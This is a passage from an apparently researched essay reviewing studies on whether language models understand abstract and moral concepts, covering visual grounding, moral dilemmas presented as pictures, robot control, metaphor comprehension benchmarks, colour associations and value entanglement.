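Most value words are abstract, and the earliest comparisons suggested that adding images to training helps models little with abstract words. Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández (2021), in *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers*, used several small models of the time to measure how similar pairs of words are in meaning. The multimodal models' scores matched human judgments better than those of the text-only BERT for concrete words, but not for abstract ones. In the same year, other researchers found no significant advantage for multimodal models on tasks that included everyday physical reasoning.

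Later results also conflict. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them, using only written questions. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger answered 85.5%, against 78.8%. The vision models' advantage was greater on questions with more concrete words, which fits the pattern from 2021.

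Pictures may not have caused this. When Meta released the vision models in 2024, it said it had trained the added visual parts without changing the language model's own parameters, so that the model's abilities with text would stay the same. A gain of nearly ten points on written questions is therefore surprising. A difference in the versions or settings that Roy and colleagues compared might explain it better than training on images.

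The gains were much smaller on the questions about the senses in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, where four multimodal models scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher than the text-only models they were built on. The larger Qwen2 model scored 62.3% in its text-only version and 63.9% in its multimodal version, while people scored 86%. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, the text-only version already scored 86%, close to people's 88%. On vision, where training on pictures should help, the text-only version scored 53% and the multimodal version only 54%, against 85% for people.

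The touch questions cover weight as well as texture and temperature, so a text-only model evidently knows a good deal about which things are heavy. This matters for value concepts because moral metaphors draw on concrete things, such as loads, even when they describe abstract ones, such as duties. A model that learned more about loads from pictures could in principle apply that knowledge to duties. But the gains on the physical questions are so small that the model would have little new knowledge to apply.

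Pictures can also make models' judgments of abstract words worse. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate about 2,000 words for concreteness, from 1 to 5, and for how easily they call up a mental image, from 1 to 7. Sometimes they also showed the model a photograph from an image search for the word. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that counts large mistakes more heavily, for Qwen2.5 and its multimodal counterpart.

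| Words rated | Text-only model | Multimodal model, no photograph | Multimodal model, with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness of abstract words | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Concreteness of concrete words | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Ease of imagining, hard-to-picture words | 1.39 | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Ease of imagining, easy-to-picture words | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Without a photograph, the multimodal model did worse than the text-only model in three of the four rows. Photographs improved its ratings of concrete and easily pictured words but made its other ratings much worse, mostly by raising them. For example, a search for "justice" might return a courthouse, and a model that focuses on the building may rate the word as more concrete than people do. Jiang and colleagues found no comparable decline when they showed retrieved photographs to 50 people. Telling the models to consider only the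 word reduced the problem.

Part of the difficulty is that pictures of an abstract idea may only repeat its metaphors. Many pictures of justice, for example, contain a statue holding a pair of scales, which is the balance metaphor in visual form. A model that sees the statue learns how people depict justice, but it could have learned about the scales from text. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bavaresco and Fernández, which found that text-only models can outperform multimodal ones at capturing the experiential side of word meaning and at matching people's brain responses.

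### Moral judgment from pictures

A model with sound moral judgment should give much the same verdict on a dilemma whether it reads about it or sees it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, using six models and three versions of each dilemma. The first version was a short text, and the second was a picture in the style of a video game with the dilemma written inside it. In the third, the model described the picture and copied out the writing, then judged the case from its own description. This version separates the effect of extra detail from the effect of the picture itself.

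In some of the dilemmas, the model must choose whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When given the dilemma as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time if this would save one person for every ten who died, and about 60% of the time if it would save ten for every one. When given a picture, it chose to act 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the ratio. LLaVA-1.6, an older research model, rarely chose to act when given text but almost always did when given a picture. Most models answered similarly from the text and from their own descriptions of the pictures, so the pictures' extra detail was not the main cause of the difference. Misreading was not the main cause either, since the models copied out the writing in the pictures with over 95% accuracy.

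The pictures also affected how the models treated harm. In the written version, Llama was less willing to act when it had to hurt someone as a means of saving the others than when the hurt was a side effect. On Yang, Xu and colleagues' scale, where negative numbers mean less willingness, Llama scored −0.42 with the text, −0.24 with the description and +0.06 with the picture. LLaVA was reluctant to act for its own benefit when given the text (−0.17) but preferred to do so when given the picture (+0.46).

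However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly consistent across the three versions, and the larger of two Qwen3 models was more consistent than the smaller, so the problem is probably not inherent in multimodal models. Yang, Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have done most of their safety training with text, which would leave the models less prepared for moral questions presented as pictures.

Some of the changes the researchers count as damage are harder to assess. When reading, the models favoured women over men and the poor over the rich. These preferences nearly disappeared with pictures, which many people would call an improvement. The experiments also compare each model's judgments of pictures with its own judgments of text, not with people's judgments, and people may judge a scene differently when they see it. For example, someone who reads "he pushed her" may condemn the man, then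 change their mind on seeing that he pushed her out of the way of a car.

A better standard would be human judgments of the same combinations of words and pictures. *MM-SCALE* (2026) provides such judgments. People rated how acceptable an act was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the dataset records whether they relied on the text, the picture or both. Researchers can use this to check whether a model that agrees with people also relies on the same source.

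*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on AI-generated pictures of people doing something wrong, with the wrongdoer's words in a speech bubble. Models did best on care and fairness and worse on sanctity, which covers purity and contamination. InternVL3-38B, for instance, scored 75% on care, 79% on fairness and 49% on sanctity. To make an acceptable version of a scene, Yan and colleagues kept the picture and changed only the words in the bubble. A model could therefore tell right from wrong largely by reading, so the scores are weak evidence of what it gets from the picture.

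### Steering a robot

A model that controls a robot has something closer to a body of its own than one that only sees bodies in pictures. General-purpose models can now control robots with some success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Anthropic has also tested models on robots and reports that newer ones are much better at turning what they see and sense into suitable actions.

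How much of the body such a model controls depends on the set-up. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate program already trained to move the robot. The controller keeps the robot on its feet while the language model decides where it should go, so the model may learn that the robot fell but never has to balance it.

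*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, also treats robots as tools that a language model can operate much as it operates software. It notes that delays between commands are long because the models are slow. By contrast, a person who trips has to react in a fraction of a second.

Steering a robot in this way need not change the model's concepts. Its parameters normally stay fixed during the task, so it uses what it learned in training and new information from the task. It can improve its plan for carrying a box without changing its concept of "burden".

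Training on robot data is different because it does alter the parameters. Developers could test whether it also alters concepts by having a model do the Lancaster ratings and answer some questions about burdens before and after the training. As in a fair test of pictures, they would need a second copy given the same amount of extra training on text. Success rates on robot tasks can't replace this test, because a robot can get better at lifting boxes without any change in its model's judgments about duties.

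### Pain, effort and fatigue

Moral metaphors draw on how a body feels as well as on how it moves. A burden is hard to bear because carrying it is painful and tiring. Robot data often leave out these feelings. A roboticist who devised a set of difficult tasks for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the company Physical Intelligence uses no force sensing. Its robots insert keys and spread peanut butter by vision alone, after a person has steered them through the task hundreds of times. The recordings contain the arm's movements and the camera's images, but not any strain the operator felt.

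Force sensors would help, because a model could learn from them that heavier loads take more force, slow a robot down and drain its battery sooner. People apply facts with the same structure to duties, such as that everyone has a limit and that help makes a task easier. But people object to unfair burdens partly because carrying them is unpleasant, and a low battery isn't unpleasant for a robot, at least on any ordinary understanding of robots.

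The best available evidence on how much this matters comes from the patients who had hardly felt pain. Their sight was normal, yet they underrated the pain in silent video clips. They did not underrate it in verbal descriptions, so words apparently made up for the missing experience where sight did not.

If models resemble them in this respect, pictures should help most when someone's face or posture shows suffering, and least when people hide their burdens. For example, a photograph of a woman smiling beside her father's bed doesn't show that she has slept three hours a night since March, but a written description can include this.

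## Do models follow what a metaphor implies or only how it is worded?

English speakers say "sharp mind" so often that a model can learn its meaning from nearby words such as "quick" and "perceptive", and can explain it without using anything it knows about knives. Working out which features of sharpness apply to minds requires more than these associations. A sharp knife separates things that lie close together, and a sharp mind similarly draws fine distinctions. Other features don't carry over. Knives go blunt with use, for example, while minds are more likely to go blunt from disuse. Someone who can sort the features this way can also interpret an unfamiliar phrase such as "a serrated mind".

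A model could likewise define a heavy responsibility as a serious one but fail to infer what follows when a second person offers to help carry it.

### Rating 300 metaphors

Researchers call the word that carries the metaphor the vehicle ("sharp") and the word it describes the topic ("mind"). *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence* (Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of 300 two-word metaphors with existing ratings from 164 native English speakers. Some metaphors were everyday phrases, such as "cold feet", and others came from poetry, such as "unkempt afternoon". The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations between a model's ratings and the human averages. Raters saw each metaphor in a sentence when judging its familiarity and aptness.

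| Judgment | What it measures | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How often the rater has met the phrase | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Metaphoricity | How metaphorical the phrase is, as opposed to literal | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | How far people can perceive what the vehicle conveys | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness | How well the vehicle captures important features of the topic | 0.24 to 0.46 |
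| Place of the metaphor | Whether the first word, the second or both carry it | 0.05 to 0.81 |

Pissani and colleagues conclude that models do well when they can rely on which words occur together, and struggle when they have to relate the vehicle to the topic. The aptness results fit this conclusion best. Noise in the human ratings can't explain those results, because the average ratings had a reliability of 0.78. A perfect judge would correlate with those averages at about 0.88, the square root of 0.78.

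The results on which words in a phrase are metaphorical don't fit this pattern. A rater has to tell vehicle from topic to see that only the second word of "early bird" is metaphorical, while both words of "smoking gun" are. Yet five of the eight models scored 0.69 or more, about as high as the models' scores on familiarity. All five had been trained to reason step by step before answering. The other three, which scored 0.05, 0.07 and 0.45, were ordinary instruction-following models. So the difficulty, at least for this judgment, may come from answering without first working through the phrase.

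### From ratings to understanding

A low correlation with human ratings is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand a mapping. When Qwen3-Next, one of the five successful models, placed the metaphor on a numerical scale, its answers correlated with people's at 0.81. When it had to answer "first", "second" or "both", it agreed with the researchers' labels barely more often than chance. Both tests used the same phrases, so the answer format must account for much of the difference.

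People's ratings of how apt a metaphor is correlated at 0.75 with their ratings of how familiar it is, which suggests that a phrase seems apt partly because people are used to it. A model could therefore understand how butter resembles slippery fingers and still disagree with people about whether "butter fingers" deserves a five or a six. In a subset of 24 metaphors, three models gave every phrase the same aptness rating in at least one version of the task, so researchers can learn little from those ratings about what the models know of any particular phrase.

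A high correlation does not establish understanding either. Pissani and colleagues mention that DiStefano and colleagues fine-tuned small, old models, including GPT-2, to predict how creative people find a metaphor. The predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.72, well above any of the eight newer models' correlations on aptness. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-2 understands metaphors better than the newer models do.

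Reading times can reveal effects of a metaphor's literal meaning that people's ratings miss. In an earlier experiment by Pissani's group, people read sentences such as "John is an early bird so he can..." and chose the next word. They took longer to pick "attend" when the alternative was "fly" than when it was "cry", so the literal meaning of "bird" was still affecting them. In a follow-up, the delay was longer when the metaphor's vehicle was more concrete. Pissani and colleagues replaced the human concreteness ratings with those from each of eight models, and none of the eight sets reproduced this result. But the analysis used only 24 metaphors, and six of the models' concreteness ratings didn't correlate significantly with people's on that subset.

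### Choosing a vehicle

Producing a metaphor is a different test from judging one. In a 2023 experiment, Al-Azary and Katz gave people abstract topics, such as boredom and persuasion, and asked them to complete a metaphor for each with one of 48 concrete nouns. People preferred nouns for things that a body can't easily interact with, and were more likely to call boredom a cloud than a pillow. They also preferred nouns with few close neighbours in meaning.

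Mangiaterra, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues (2025), in *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors without a body*, repeated the experiment with four sizes of GPT-2. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Boredom is a", and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 48 nouns. The three larger versions favoured nouns with few close neighbours, as people did. In all four versions, how easily a body can interact with the thing named made no significant difference.

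They infer that even huge amounts of text can't replace bodily experience. GPT-2 is too weak a model to support this. It dates from 2019, and its largest version is more than 400 times smaller than the largest model in Pissani's study. The comparison also uses 24 nouns for things that are easy to interact with and 24 for things that are hard to interact with, so it could easily miss a modest effect. People were also trying to make a good metaphor, whereas GPT-2 was only continuing a sentence.

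The human preference is also an imperfect measure of whether someone follows a mapping, because people often use loads and scales, which are easy to handle, as vehicles for duty and fairness. Al-Azary and Katz explain the preference by how much meaning a word carries. Someone who calls boredom a pillow has to set aside much of what they know about pillows, while someone who calls it a cloud has less to set aside.

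Other results on bodily words are mixed. Mangiaterra and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT did better on metaphors about a psychological trait than on those about a physical one. But larger language models have interpreted metaphorical sentences better when the action was more bodily, and neither word length nor concreteness explained the difference.

### The colour of mathematics

When a metaphor draws on a single sense, models can be compared with people who have less of that sense. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical or Embodied?*, compared colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and an OpenAI language model. Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5 and reports that the study included more than 500 men with normal vision and over 150 colour-blind men. The men chose from a dozen colours to match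 words that mostly have no obvious colour, including emotions, academic subjects, numbers and invented words. GPT-3.5 answered each question more than 100 times.

Typically, 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same colour for a word, compared with the 8% expected from random choice. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from people's. People and GPT-3.5 both most often chose blue for mathematics, but for "gricker" people chose grey and GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. The choices of colour-blind and colour-seeing people were much more similar to each other than to GPT-3.5's.

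In the AIhub interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that this counts against a common view that colour-blind people learn about colour mainly from how others talk. If they did, their answers should have been closer to the model's. Guilbeault suggests that they also draw on emotion, sound and the colours or shades they do see. The comparison can't show which of these explains the result, because most colour-blind people see many colours and both groups of men had a human upbringing, which GPT-3.5 did not. People born blind would have made a cleaner comparison.

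GPT-3.5 had more trouble when the researchers asked for the opposite of a colour association. People most often chose pink as the opposite of mathematics, while the model chose purple. Guilbeault calls many of its answers nonsensical, but the only standard for a correct opposite here is what most people choose. Its difficulty with new metaphors is more informative. According to USC Chan, the university division where the study's senior author works, the model failed more often than people on phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy". A reader can work out this phrase by knowing that faces redden with anger or embarrassment and that burgundy is a deeper red. People have written about red faces for centuries, so text contains the facts needed for this inference.

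Painters were the most likely to explain new colour metaphors through their experience of colour. This may reflect how they reason or only how they like to explain themselves, and it does not show whether their interpretations are better. A text-only model that explained a metaphor by recalling mixing paint would be making up the memory.

A stronger model did much better at matching colours to concepts. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly each of 71 colours was associated with concepts that included evil, greed, justice, love and peace. In the first experiment, it was given the colours only as the six-character codes that web designers use. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's. An earlier report on the project, *Estimating human color-concept associations from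 multimodal language models*, gives an average correlation of 0.67, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 depending on the concept. When Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts, people could tell what the colours stood for, sometimes more easily than with colours based on human ratings.

GPT-4 had also trained on images, but web pages include colour codes in their text, so even a text-only model could learn something about colour. Given this result, GPT-3.5's odd choices may not be typical of language models.

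Colour metaphors are a limited guide to metaphors of burden or balance. A person can infer hardly anything else about envy from knowing that it is green, whereas the burden metaphor has many implications.

### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

If a model relies on wording, it should do worse when someone rewrites a sentence without changing its meaning. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested this on five datasets of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For example, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" is supposed to follow from "Her mind is a steel trap". They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language.

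Models generally did better with the metaphors than with the literal versions. The table shows the accuracy of the best model overall, Qwen2.5-72B, and the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. A low number means the two sentences share most of their wording.

| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edits, metaphorical | Edits, literal |
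|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared wording and short sentences affect the models' performance more than metaphor does. Four of the datasets fit this conclusion well, since accuracy falls as the number of edits rises. Meta4XNLI is the exception, because the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA even though it has by far the longest sentences and the most edits. It is the only one of the five built from naturally occurring text, which makes it the best guide to ordinary use.

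The literal versions had faults too, as the researchers acknowledge. Some still contained metaphors, and others changed the meaning. Command R+ turned a woman who was Chanel's muse into a woman who worked as a model, and Qwen's denial that this made her a muse was then scored as an error. Command R+ also rewrote the steel trap as a very sharp mind with an excellent memory, and Qwen no longer accepted that the woman remembers everything. The researchers counted this as an error too, but Qwen's answer was reasonable, because people with excellent memories do forget things.

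The study still gives good reason to distrust high scores on these datasets. Figurative-NLI forms true pairs by replacing a literal verb with a metaphorical one, and false pairs by replacing it with its opposite. A model can get such pairs right just by knowing what the metaphorical verb usually means.

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in seven models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. In one test, the models explained pairs of contrasting metaphors, such as having the appetite of an elephant or of a chipmunk. A separate program turned each explanation into a vector. The researchers then measured how far that vector was from the plane through three others, which represented the two human interpretations of the pair ("I can eat a lot" and "I eat little") and a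 literal paraphrase.

A large distance suggests that the explanation is about a different feature. For instance, one model interpreted monks with the honour of a lawyer as monks who "had the privilege of legal representation". It followed the word "lawyer" and missed the intended meaning, that the monks weren't honourable. Its explanation lay 0.79 from the plane, compared with 0.12 for monks with the honour of a knight. But the distances have no absolute scale, so they don't show how often models go wrong. And because the plane runs through both opposites, an explanation could lie close to it and still reverse the metaphor's meaning.

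In a multiple-choice version, models had to pick the right meaning of a sentence such as "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue" from four options, three of which said that the blanket was warm. They scored between 46% and 52%, which Ye and colleagues describe as near chance, although random guessing among four options would give 25%. The metaphors came from Fig-QA, on which the three largest models that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested scored 82% to 89% in a yes-or-no format. The way the researchers built the question probably explains part of the gap.

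In another test, models listed 20 substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. If the two lists shared a word, the pair scored 100%. Otherwise, it scored the similarity of the two closest words. Averages ran from about 65% to 82%. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that words keep stable associations whatever the context, but they caution that it doesn't prove models ignore context. A model that uses context could still score high, because two lists of 20 will often share a word, and for a common metaphor the usual substitute is also the right one. Ye and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

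The models were also more likely to detect a metaphor when the researchers had broken the sentence's grammar. In one case, they replaced the metaphorical verb in "The council appealed by case stated" with the noun "complainant". Such changes raised DeepSeek-R1's detection rate from 29% to 46% across the whole set. The models seem to treat odd wording as a sign of metaphor. This needn't harm their understanding, since people also use "appealed" correctly without noticing that it is a metaphor.

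In 2023, Wachowiak and Gromann reported a more damaging tendency, which Ye and colleagues call the trigger word effect. A word such as "arm" could push a model towards an interpretation about war, even when nothing in the sentence supported it. A model with this tendency might misinterpret a sentence about a duty someone enjoys as describing suffering because it contains the word "burden".

A model's internal states also suggest that it processes the figurative meaning of each word differently. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares these states on literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", "heavy", "sharp" and "bright". The metaphorical uses of "cold" and "heavy" led to words about emotion, those of "sharp" to social tone and those of "bright" to intelligence. Adding the difference between the two states for "sharp" during a sentence about a heavy mood made the model turn to "sharp", so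 there was no general switch from literal to figurative language. Subtracting the differences restored the literal sense of "cold", "sharp" and "bright", sometimes only at double strength, but "heavy" became "too dark" and never regained its sense of weight. This would make sense if the model stores the heavy mood as a separate sense of the word, as many adults may do. It doesn't show whether the model can still use facts about weight when a new metaphor requires them.

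### Metaphors nobody has explained yet

The best contrary evidence comes from a study in which Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) gave GPT-4 metaphors from Serbian poems in English translation, which were unlikely to be in its training data. Judges rated its interpretations above those of university students. The researchers also gave GPT-4 metaphors they had reversed. People who hear that sharks are lawyers usually take the speaker to mean that lawyers are sharks, and GPT-4 interpreted the reversed metaphors in the same way.

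A model that knew only the usual sense of each phrase could not have done this, since these phrases had no usual sense. The ratings are limited evidence because judges may reward fluent, detailed writing, which GPT-4 produces more easily than a student does. But an interpretation still has to identify relevant features of the vehicle to be convincing. In 2023, Hu and colleagues had found that larger models came close to people at interpreting language that depends on context, and closest on metaphor.

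GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Even the eight models in Pissani's study date from 2025 or earlier. The poor results above are therefore weaker evidence of limits in today's models than in the models tested.

### What a test of entailments would need

A model that can explain a metaphor may not be able to reason with it. MiQA, which Comșa and colleagues published in 2022, comes closest to testing entailments. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri describe it as a dataset of 300 metaphorical questions with paired implications, where a model must say whether each implication is true. Fig-QA also helps, by pairing metaphors that start alike but have opposite meanings. But most of its items require only a restatement ("The computer is a turtle" means that it runs slowly), not a further conclusion.

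A fuller test would start from an unfamiliar metaphor and change only the thing its subject is compared to. Suppose Ana once did Ben a favour, and people in their town say that a favour is a block of ice. In another version of the story, they say it is a block of granite.

| Question | Ice | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Would the block itself last a summer outdoors? | No | Yes |
| Can Ana still expect Ben to return the favour after ten years? | Probably not | Yes |
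| Ben owes Ana a lift to the airport. Can Ana collect half of it today and half next month? | No | No |

The top row checks whether the model gets the literal facts right, so that researchers don't mistake an error about ice for a failure to follow the metaphor. The middle row tests an entailment. Ice and granite are both cold and hard, and the sentences are otherwise identical, so the model has to use the fact that ice melts. In the bottom row, people can split either block, but half a lift to the airport is useless, so a model that applies every property of blocks to favours will answer incorrectly.

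Each item would also need answers from many people and a reworded version to detect the reliance on shared wording that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri suspected. The model would get credit only if it answered the whole set correctly, since it could get any one answer right by luck.

No published test seems to combine all of these parts, although each is easy enough to build. Researchers could use the same format for duty and fairness by comparing them to things nobody has compared them to before. They would have to keep the test items off the web, because a model trained on the answers could pass by repeating them.

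## How do models represent abstract concepts such as justice and harm?

By one standard, a model has learned a concept correctly if its internal structure resembles people's. Researchers can test this indirectly, from what the model associates with a word, or directly, from the numbers the network computes while processing the word. In 2026 several groups applied these methods to moral and other abstract concepts.

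### What an abstract word brings to mind

Justice is not a physical object that people can point to, so psychologists study concepts like it by asking people what the word brings to mind. In one German study, participants listed associations for 296 abstract nouns, and the researchers sorted the associations into four categories. For "sympathy", a hug would count as sensorimotor, friends as social, joy as an internal state, and the sun as verbal, a category that covers symbolic links and other abstract words.

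*The Grounding Gap* describes the same task with 21 language models and English versions of 293 of the nouns. Each model listed four associations for each noun ten times, to match the ten people who had answered for each noun. The researchers calculated the share of each noun's associations that fell into each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns. To score well, a model has to mention feelings for the same nouns that people do.

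| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimate for a second group) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. Larger models did not consistently score higher. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.37, while a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion had the lowest score, 0.20. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Sensory and bodily associations were roughly as common in the models' lists as in people's, but the models often attached them to different nouns.

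Changing the instructions didn't close the gap between the models and people. When the researchers asked for twelve associations instead of four, the models still mentioned internal states at about half the human rate or less. Telling the models to recall personal experiences of the concept lowered the correlation for all three models in the table. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of helped Claude most, but raised the correlation only to 0.34.

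A second experiment used a guessing game in which people or models wrote five clues to a word for an imagined partner. On 235 abstract words, the best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people would score about 0.92. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, and the human figure was again 0.92. Because even 0.53 is far below the human figure, the gap is better described as wider for abstract words. The researchers instead take the concrete-word scores as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

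For the German nouns, the researchers mostly used a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to sort these associations into categories. It chose the same category as a human coder 67% of the time, close to the 69% agreement between the two researchers who sorted a sample by hand. Replacing Gemini's labels with human ones for three leading models changed the average correlation by only about 0.01, so Gemini's sorting errors can't explain the gap.

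The human benchmark of 0.97 is less reliable. It estimates how closely a second group of German speakers would match the first if the same people sorted both sets of answers. The study had no group of English speakers whose answers were sorted by Gemini, and such a group would probably match less closely. A fairer benchmark would probably narrow the gap but not remove it, because the guessing game avoids the change of language and produced a gap almost as large.

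### Information that models don't volunteer

The same models did much better when they only had to rate nouns on named scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, morality or space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. The ratings covered 751 nouns, many of them concrete, so the researchers also compared rating with listing on the 93 nouns and three categories common to both tasks. On average, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

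Models evidently have a lot of information about feelings that they don't include in their answers unless prompted. A model may rate "betrayal" as highly emotional and still list "treason" and "secrets" before anger or grief. Those words are related to betrayal, but putting feelings second could lead to mistakes in moral judgment, because people who describe a decision to a model rarely remind it to consider how everyone will feel. The study tested single words, though, and a full description of a case often mentions feelings that a single word doesn't.

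The researchers looked for this information inside two Gemma 3 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers can then see which words activate each feature. For most of the scales, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes more closely than the model's own ratings did. The main exceptions were space, quantity and time.

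The features were imperfect measures of the kinds of experience they tracked. One that tracked sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked movement ratings responded to forceful or momentous events. Amplifying a feature made the smaller model list more associations of the matching kind, so the features affect what it writes. But pushing a model towards social associations for every noun doesn't teach it which nouns people find social.

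Post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, seems to account for part of the gap. The researchers compared two models with their base versions, which had not been post-trained.

| | Correlation with people | Internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.41 | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.37 | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.45 | 22.5% | 48.9% |
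| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 0.36 | 17.6% | 44.0% |

Tuning apparently makes these models mention feelings less often, perhaps because developers reward informative, dictionary-like answers. Tuning doesn't explain the excess of verbal associations, since the base models show it too. The base models also needed three worked examples to do the task, and the choice of examples changed their answers, so the comparison between base and tuned models is rough.

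### How to compute an attribute direction

Researchers can also search a model's internal states for a property they choose in advance, such as moral goodness. At each layer, the network represents the text it has read so far as a vector of thousands of numbers, its activations. An attribute direction is a direction among these vectors along which items are ordered by the property. The simplest way to find one is to collect the activations for some good examples and some bad ones, and subtract one average from the other:

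*d* = (mean activation for good examples) − (mean activation for bad examples)

A new sentence's score is how far its activation *x* lies along this direction, given by the projection *x*·*d* / |*d*|.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two sentences about good deeds have activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), which average (4, 4), and two about bad deeds have (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average (1, 0). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the moral direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence about a kind act at (5, 5) scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and one about a cruel act at (2, 1) scores 2.

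Suppose both new sentences are perfectly grammatical. Whether the model's grammar scores reflect this depends on the angle between its grammar direction and its moral direction.

| Direction | Score of the kind sentence (5, 5) | Score of the cruel sentence (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral goodness (0.6, 0.8) | 7 | 2 |
| Grammar, at right angles to the moral direction (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Grammar, partly aligned with the moral direction (1, 0) | 5 | 2 |

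When the two directions are at right angles, the grammar scores are equal, as they should be. When the directions partly align, the kind sentence gets a higher grammar score just for being kind. Researchers measure this alignment with the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine in the last row is 0.6.

### Good deeds, good grammar and good watches

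People call deeds, sentences and watches good without confusing moral, grammatical and economic value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep these kinds of value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each, from flawless to full of grammatical errors, so that moral and grammatical quality varied independently across the 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices that the nurse is wearing a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

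People easily separated morality from grammar. Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set of sentences, one group for morality and the other for grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05). Many models were worse at separating the two. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, while people rated it 8.22.

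The table shows how strongly some of the models' ratings followed people's moral ratings of the same actions, which should have been irrelevant.

| | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
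| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Cho and colleagues call this mixing of distinct kinds of value "value entanglement". A model can evidently separate one pair of values and still mix another. Morality had little effect on grammar ratings in the two closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, or in the open Qwen3 32B, but all three rated objects as more valuable when the objects appeared beside good deeds. In Gemma 3 27B, morality had a strong effect on grammar ratings and a weak one on price.

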